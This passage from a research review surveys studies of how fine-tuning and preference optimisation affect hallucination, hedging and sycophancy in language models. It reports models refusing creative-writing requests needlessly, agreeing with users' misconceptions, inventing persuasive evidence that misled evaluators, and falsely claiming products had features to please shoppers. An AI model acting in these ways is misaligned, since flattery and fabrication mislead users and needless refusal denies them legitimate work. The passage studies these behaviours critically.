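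At the earlier point, the Unknown examples did practically no harm, since deleting them from the training set hardly changed the results. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, which it learned much more slowly. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised the remaining Unknown examples. When half of the examples were Unknown, it fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

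A simple regression over all the training runs fits this pattern well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. Unknown examples that the model has seen but not yet learned don't enter the formula.

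The researchers also trained models on one category at a time:

| Training examples | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes | On HighlyKnown facts, best point | On HighlyKnown facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

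After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered such questions correctly under every prompt. Based on each category's share, HighlyKnown facts account for roughly 10 of the 12 points of accuracy lost. Errors on Unknown test questions could hardly increase, because the model already got 99% of them wrong.

The table also qualifies the advice to train on well-known facts. MaybeKnown examples gave the best results, mainly because they taught the model to answer other MaybeKnown questions. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' findings, since the better-known half of a dataset probably contains many facts of this kind.

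Gekhman and colleagues attribute their results to imitation because the harm spread to seven types of question absent from the training data. Learning unknown places in answer to "Where is X located?" made the model worse at "Who founded Y?", which suggests a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. But damage to shared weights could also spread across question types. Replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented the late decline. Both explanations predict this, because the model no longer practises making up answers and no longer has new facts to store.

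Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it is harder to apply to a real instruction mixture, where different tasks reach their best point at different times. Filtering out Unknown examples avoids that problem, and Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 kept their instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues' own study used only one model, and 50 passes is far more than most developers use.

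### A few examples, all of them unfamiliar

Harm can appear after only three passes over the training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject studied and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on short biographies. They used half of the 2,000 for SFT questions and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 were new to the model.

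The comparison model trained on questions about familiar people only. In each of four other models, the researchers replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the new people:

| Attribute with only new people | Accuracy on that attribute | Average change on the other three | Change on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% to 25.2% | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |
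| Death year | 65.0% to 32.2% | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Subject studied | 51.9% to 24.4% | −1.0 points | −3.4 points |
| University | 44.2% to 17.9% | −1.6 points | −5.6 points |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by half or more, even though every test question was about a person from the biographies. Part of this drop may have occurred because the training data no longer paired that question with any familiar person.

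A further experiment partly separates the two causes. Accuracy fell only slowly when the researchers replaced a small share of the familiar people with new ones, but it collapsed when they used the same few new people and no familiar ones. The number of new facts was the same both times, so interference from those facts can't explain the difference. Either the model lacked practice in recalling this attribute, or it learned that the name in such a question doesn't help, which is the shortcut that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

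Attention measurements support the shortcut explanation. Dang and colleagues recorded how much attention the model paid to the person's name in layers 12 to 24 of 28, just before it answered. As the share of new people rose, the model paid less attention to the name and made more errors. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors. However, on the real-world questions, accuracy improved under the penalty while attention to the name fell further, so attention can't be the whole explanation. The penalised models also trained for up to ten passes instead of three.

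The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, gives stronger evidence. The model trains first on new people only, then on a small set of familiar ones at the end. When this set made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on familiar people and was much better than after training on the same data in random order. KnownPatch also helped substantially on attributes that the final set didn't cover. A few questions about some people can't restore overwritten facts about others, so the model must have kept many of the facts it seemed to have lost.

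The harm spread to questions with similar wording, whatever they meant. Dang and colleagues taught the model a reasoning task about new people, then tested it on rephrased versions:

| Test question, compared with the training question | Share of tokens in common | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
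| Different words, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Asking whether a birth year is even uses nearly the same words as asking whether it is odd, but performance fell far more on the even question than on a paraphrase of the original question.

Because updating all the weights could be seen as just more pretraining, the researchers also trained a model on the question-and-answer pairs as ordinary text. The harm appeared here too, so continued pretraining on a narrow set of facts does not protect against it. The harm grew with the number of updates. With new people in the birth-year questions, accuracy on familiar people's birth years was 56.0% instead of 65.5% when each update used 16 texts. When each update used only one text, which meant more updates, it was 1.9% instead of 41.9%.

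### Do new facts overwrite old ones?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue for interference as the explanation. They count an error only when the model gives a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly before tuning. They repeated the earlier experiment with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked at 93% within two passes over the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

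The study compared three possible reasons why fine-tuning on new facts increases fabrication. If the model had run out of capacity, any large set of new facts should push out old ones. If it had learned to give ungrounded answers, any unknown facts should do similar harm, whatever names they contained. If new facts interfered with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how closely the new names resembled the old.

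To test these predictions, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by between 0 and 4 points.

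That result rules out a shortage of capacity, at least at this scale. The researchers then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of code, and measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the new places were to those of real cities:

| 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
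| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces of code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece of code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order is the same in both columns. The internal representations of real cities also drifted further during training on name-like places (11%) than during training on codes (5%).

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. A matrix $W$ stores each subject as a vector $k$ (its key), paired with another vector for its answer. Learning that a new place $j$ is in Greece changes $W$, and with it the score that a known city $h$ gives to each country $y$:

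$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score}_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output vector for country $y$, $u_{a_j}$ is the vector for the new place's country, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. If the keys had no overlap, Milan's score wouldn't change.

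Many such pushes add up, and in this account the chance of forgetting a city rises with the ratio of $\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}$ to the margin by which its right answer led beforehand. Here $S_h$ is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the city, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors.

This account fits the results for 10,000 places but not the comparison across scales. If we take the measured similarities as the overlaps, a million codes at 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can give at most 10,000, because similarity can't exceed 1. The codes should then have caused much more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The measured similarity may include a component that the representations of all places share, in which case it overstates the overlap that contributes to forgetting.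 As it stands, the account explains why similar names cause more forgetting, but not the size of the effect.

The experiment with codes also doesn't rule out imitation. A model might learn to guess about anything that looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and continue to answer normally about Milan. Dang and colleagues found that harm follows similarity of wording, and imitation would produce the same ordering. The experiment does rule out a habit of guessing that spreads equally to every question.

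### Freezing and self-distillation

A separate experiment provides a better test of imitation. Kaplan and colleagues trained on the same mixture of known and Unknown facts but updated only part of the network, freezing the rest:

| Layers updated | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
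| All, with no Unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

The model that updated only its attention layers trained on the same 8,000 unfamiliar answers as the others. It could have learned to guess, and to shift its attention away from names, but it lost less than 3 points compared with training on known facts alone. For well-known facts, then, the damage comes from storing the new facts, and exposure alone does little. However, the test included only HighlyKnown facts, which should best survive a shift in attention according to Ghosal and colleagues' formula. The facts about invented people in Dang and colleagues' study were much less well learned, since even the comparison model answered only about half of the questions about them correctly.

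Freezing suits developers who want to teach a format and no new facts. For those who want both, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, save a copy as a "teacher", and then continue on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

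$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the teacher $\theta_1$. With $\lambda$ at 1, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Methods that instead limit changes to the weights, including LoRA and weight decay, left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

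Ordinary instruction data contain fewer isolated facts, and the damage is smaller. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca:

| Model | Accuracy on known facts | Preferred responses on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Accuracy after standard SFT was about 7 points below the best seen in any run, but less than 3 points below the base model's. Learning the question format raised accuracy at first, but later forgetting cancelled that gain.

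### Rewriting the answers to fit the model

If unfamiliar answers increase fabrication, developers can remove them from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied this idea to individual claims in 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written dataset. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses another model to split each example answer into separate claims and write five questions about each one. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this test, 79% of the claims that required knowledge were known. The other model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

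Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with other ways of selecting claims. UNIT-cut, an earlier method, removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. (FLAME, which trains on the base model's answers without checking them, did no better than ordinary SFT.) The researchers asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim. One can work out the number of unsupported claims from the figures they report:

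| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims, approx. | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims and half of the supported ones, mainly by making the model refuse half of the requests. Almost all of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model made things up. UNIT-cut removed only about a third of the unsupported claims but kept nearly all the supported ones. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where such caution makes no sense.

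The researchers tested the cause directly by varying the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version of the training set used the same prompts and had 302 refusals among its 2,079 examples.

| Known share of knowledge claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims, approx. | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 6,500 | 39.5% |
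| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 5,700 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This matches Kang and colleagues' hypothesis that a model learns to refuse unfamiliar questions when refusals are the only training replies paired with unfamiliar material, but learns to supply details when other training answers are full of unfamiliar details. Interference can't easily explain a change in whether the model attempts an answer at all.

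The 50% and 0% versions barely differ, so removing some of the unknown claims may achieve little if many remain. The comparison isn't perfect, since the answers in the 100% version contained more claims (16.5 on average, against 12.6 in the 0% version).

Becker and colleagues also ran the biography test on the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which gives a rare count of falsehoods after each stage of post-training:

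| Olmo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims, approx. | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| After RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |
| Recall Rewrite on the base model | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 47.3% |

The SFT checkpoint made the most unsupported claims, and the later stages more than halved the number as refusals rose. Recall Rewrite reached a similarly low count with SFT alone. The improvement across the official stages didn't extend to WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects. The figures for that test imply about 2,000 unsupported claims after SFT, 2,300 after DPO and 2,000 after RLVR, and the models refused at most 29 of 500 requests.

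### Lowering confidence in doubtful tokens

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps doubtful claims in the training answers but reduces how confidently the model learns them. It gives each sentence a risk score for how weakly supported it is. For tokens that state facts in risky sentences, it adds a penalty to the loss proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token in the example answer. The value of $-\log(1-p)$ is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99, so the penalty is strongest when the model is nearly certain. It applies only if the token would still be the model's top choice after its probability was scaled down according to the risk. The scaling reduces the probability of a token with the maximum risk score to zero, so the method never penalises the most doubtful tokens.

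The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Qwen3-4B is hard to distinguish from chance. Its score showed no clear trend as the researchers increased the weight of the extra term from 0 to 1, with successive values of 74.0, 73.7, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.1.

PRISM provides little evidence on either explanation. Its factual tests give the model reference passages, so they don't measure recall from memory. Its risk scores describe how well supported a claim is, not whether the model knows it. A claim can be well supported and still be new to the model, as Solheim's birthday would be.

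### Different errors, with some overlap

Imitation and interference mostly account for different errors. If a model never learned Solheim's birthday, SFT has no stored fact to damage. SFT can still change whether the model gives a date or a response such as "I don't know", and experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues show that this depends largely on the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. Interference better explains errors about facts that the base model had learned well. These errors appeared when the model stored new facts, increased with the similarity of the names, and nearly disappeared when frozen layers prevented the model from learning the new facts.

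The two explanations differ on what happens to facts that the model has stored weakly. Storing new facts might distort them, or training on unfamiliar examples might teach the model to pay less attention to the name that would retrieve them. The success of KnownPatch favours the second explanation, but Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference could also block access to facts without erasing them. In that case, the two explanations would describe much the same process.

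The kind of error also determines which remedy will work. Self-distillation protects what a model knew, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether it reduces fabrication about things the model never knew. Recall Rewrite reduces that kind of fabrication, but it also makes the model refuse many questions. In the earlier formula for false claims, $F=w\times n\times q$, interference raises only $q$, the share of claims that are false. Imitation can also raise $w$ and $n$, by leading the model to answer more questions and give more details in each answer.

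For an assistant tuned on varied data for a few passes, imitation is probably a larger problem than interference. Ordinary instruction tuning on Alpaca lowered accuracy on known facts by at most about 7 points, whereas changing the unfamiliar claims in the Open Assistant answers reduced unsupported claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and interference could matter more when a developer trains for many passes on a narrow set of new facts.

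## How does preference optimisation affect truthfulness and hedging?

Whether preference optimisation makes a model more truthful depends on what the raters can check. The usual explanation of how it goes wrong is that raters can't verify every fact, so they favour answers that sound confident, detailed or agreeable. The reward model learns these preferences from their choices, and training then moves the language model towards answers that earn a high reward.

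Researchers have tested each link, and the evidence is strongest that reward models give much lower scores to answers that express doubt. The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes false answers more persuasive is weaker, because the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

### What raters favour

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how tone affects raters by varying the assertiveness of model outputs. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also skewed their judgement of which outputs contained errors. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes.

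Existing preference data show a weaker pattern. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets for hedges such as "I think it's" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. The raters seem to have preferred plain statements with neither.

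These differences are small, and they may not reflect a dislike of hedging. In the same study, models' hedged answers to exam questions were right 32% of the time, while their emphatic answers were right 53% of the time. A rater who only noticed errors would therefore reject hedged answers more often. Also, one of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of the choices came from people.

### How reward models score doubt

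Zhou, Hwang and colleagues then tested an open reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by a plain, emphatic or hedged opening to an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets themselves, though, raters chose hedged texts only about 9% less often than plain ones.

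The comparison is rough because an isolated opening is an odd thing to score. Still, the reward model seems to have turned a slight tendency in its training data into something close to a rule, possibly because only about one text in 20 contained a hedge, so it had few examples of hedged answers that raters liked.

Reward models also favour responses that state a high confidence score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10) confidence score to pairs of good and bad responses. Of two copies of the same response, the one with the higher confidence score consistently got the higher reward, even when the response was bad. When the good response had the low score and the bad one had the high score, the reward models became much worse at telling the two apart. A model trained with DPO had the same bias when the researchers used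 it as a reward model.

The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts from the order that an unbiased reward $r$ should follow:

$$r(C)\;\ge\;r(C+U)\;\ge\;r(I+U)\;\ge\;r(I)$$

Every reward model in the study scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with an expression of uncertainty at the start. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

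A mild bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on a language model trained on them. If raters chose plain answers over hedged ones 55% of the time, as in the earlier example of the two birthdays, a model that hedged half of its answers before training would hedge only 12% of them afterwards.

### What happens to the model's own words

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models to say how certain they were of their answers to exam questions. GPT-3, its SFT version and the Llama 2 base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty. Most RLHF models expressed certainty more often, although Llama 2 7B Chat still hedged more. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers from nine released models contained either kind of expression, but the questions were multiple-choice, which encourages answering with just a letter.

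Stated confidence also rose in experiments by Leng and colleagues, who asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On a set of common-sense questions, SFT models used a range of ratings, but after RLHF or DPO the ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF makes a model's stated confidence less well calibrated, but their results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons between the SFT model and the RLHF model. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. For a model that is overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average stated confidence must have been about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% afterwards. RLHF therefore improved calibration on this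 test by making the model right more often. For Mistral-7B, the ECE of direct answers changed by less than 0.02 on every test.

Hedges remain a poor guide to errors in 2026. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the models' wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The tests don't compare training stages, so they can't show how much of this comes from preference optimisation.

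Missing hedges matter because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 participants saw the opening of an AI system's answer to a hard question about capital cities and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10%.

Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a longer version of the game, the system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions and then used hedges correctly for the remaining 30. Participants made the right decision in 86% of those later rounds. When the system instead hedged on five early answers that turned out to be right, the figure was 98%.

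### Agreeing with the user

A rater may also favour an answer because it matches what the user believes. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much raters reward it, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and the researchers fitted a model of the raters' choices:

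$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

In the formula, $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, also made raters more likely to choose a response. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

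Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and had the preference model used to train Claude 2 score different replies. The model preferred a reply that agreed with the user over a short correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake over the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. These comparisons favoured the agreeing replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using a similar preference model. The 95% figure also partly reflects a preference for detail, since the short corrections gave no explanation. Human raters, who had no internet access, generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

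During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes and followed their guesses less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so this stage can't be its only source.

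Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the source in 13 open checkpoints. A model changes its answer less often if it was more confident to begin with, so they separated the influence of a user's claim from the strength of the original answer:

$$\mathrm{gap}=\log p(\hat a)-\log p(x),\qquad \mathrm{push}=\mathrm{gap}_0-\mathrm{gap}(s)$$

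Suppose a model's own answer to a multiple-choice question is $\hat a$, and the user suggests another answer, $x$, in a sentence $s$. Let $\mathrm{gap}_0$ be the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$ in log-probability (natural log) before the suggestion, and $\mathrm{gap}(s)$ the lead afterwards. The push is the drop in this lead, and the model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as $\mathrm{gap}_0$. If a base model gives $\hat a$ 60% and $x$ 20%, its original lead is 1.1. If a tuned model gives them 95% and 1%, its original lead is 4.6. A push of 2 can change the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

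With this measure, two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Base models rarely gave way to a bare objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), but every post-trained checkpoint did so more often than its base model. Some of these checkpoints had gone through SFT but no preference training, so the behaviour doesn't depend on raters' choices alone. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned confident answers about as often as uncertain ones.

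### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

A model rewarded for whatever raters accept could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, evaluators had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument for its choice, and to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

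| Task | Increase in outputs judged right | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more coherent, and one included made-up statistics that an evaluator found persuasive. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs after RLHF, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

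The training behind these results was far from normal, though researchers often cited them as evidence of what normal RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the language model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

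They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely exceeded chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention these limits.

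The human results still show that people found those particular models convincing, but not that RLHF has this effect when the reward model can check an answer against the evidence. The results are more relevant to a question such as Ingrid Solheim's birthday, where the language model may not have learned the answer and the reward model can't verify it. The reward then can't depend on whether the date is right, so training can improve only how the answer sounds. In Wen and colleagues' own control, models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often, which is consistent with this reading.

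### Claims made without regard to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the user can't check an answer until later. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a user who wants a product with a particular feature. The user can see only the price. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, and compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

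| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before | Claimed it was present, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row directly measures fabrication. Before RLHF, the assistant usually said it didn't know, but afterwards it claimed in more than four out of five cases that the product had the feature. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

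The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features, and used its answer probabilities to measure its beliefs. After RLHF, these beliefs were not much less accurate, but the model's claims followed them less closely. The researchers measure this with a Bullshit Index, $\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its claim (1 for "true", 0 for "false"). An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

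A lower standard for saying "yes" could account for that whole rise, without the model having become indifferent to the truth. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model claims a feature is present whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the model lowers its threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. The table is better evidence because it shows directly how often the assistant made claims it had no basis for.

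The effect was also much weaker outside the shopping tests, where unverified claims became 55.6% more frequent, compared with only 9.4% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge applied these labels, and human annotators agreed with each other only slightly about them. The experiment rewarded satisfaction before users could discover the truth. Preference data that cover many tasks and include checkable answers should create a weaker incentive to please users at the expense of truth.

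Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true, so a count of false statements would not capture it. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of users' purchases. After RLHF, selective truths, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks, did nearly twice as much damage as before, and more than unverified claims did.

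### Longer answers and the limits of checking

Raters can have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, but more detail also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent. An answer with five claims contains 0.5 false claims on average and has a 41% chance of containing at least one. If preference training leads the model to make 15 claims instead, the average rises to 1.5 and the chance to 79%, even though the model's knowledge and the share of its claims that are false haven't changed.

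A rater with limited time may not notice that the longer answer contains three times as many falsehoods. If she checks three randomly chosen claims from each answer, she has the same 27% chance of finding an error in each. The longer answer looks just as accurate and contains three times as much information, so she has good reason to prefer it. This could explain why, in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's SFT and RLHF models, more of the RLHF model's responses contained a falsehood even though its individual statements were about as reliable.

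This incentive has limits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research in which reward scores rose with length when the extra words carried real information, but levelled off beyond about 100 tokens. It also covers work finding that models write longer answers when uncertain, and that these answers recall less of the correct information. In such cases, the share of false claims may rise along with their number.

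### Evidence in the other direction

Preference training can also make a model more truthful. Analysis by Sharma and colleagues shows that raters reward accuracy when they can recognise it. The researchers also prompted a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then used the preference model for Claude 2 to pick the best of thousands of responses. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness did the choosing.

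Some of the earlier results for whole models are consistent with this. InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA, and Olmo 3 7B made fewer unsupported claims in biographies after DPO. Developers can strengthen this effect by building preference data specifically for factual accuracy.

Preference-trained models can also give useful estimates of their own confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five RLHF models for an answer and the probability that it was right. They compared this stated confidence with the models' answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples per question because most of the companies didn't publish token probabilities. The table gives the calibration error for trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). In the last column, the model gave four answers, each with a probability, and the researchers used the most likely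 one.

| Model | Trivia, sampled | Trivia, stated | Science, sampled | Science, stated | Science, stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

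On trivia, stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. On science questions, a single stated probability was slightly better for three models and worse for both versions of Claude, but asking for four guesses helped all five. The researchers tried asking for several guesses because considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

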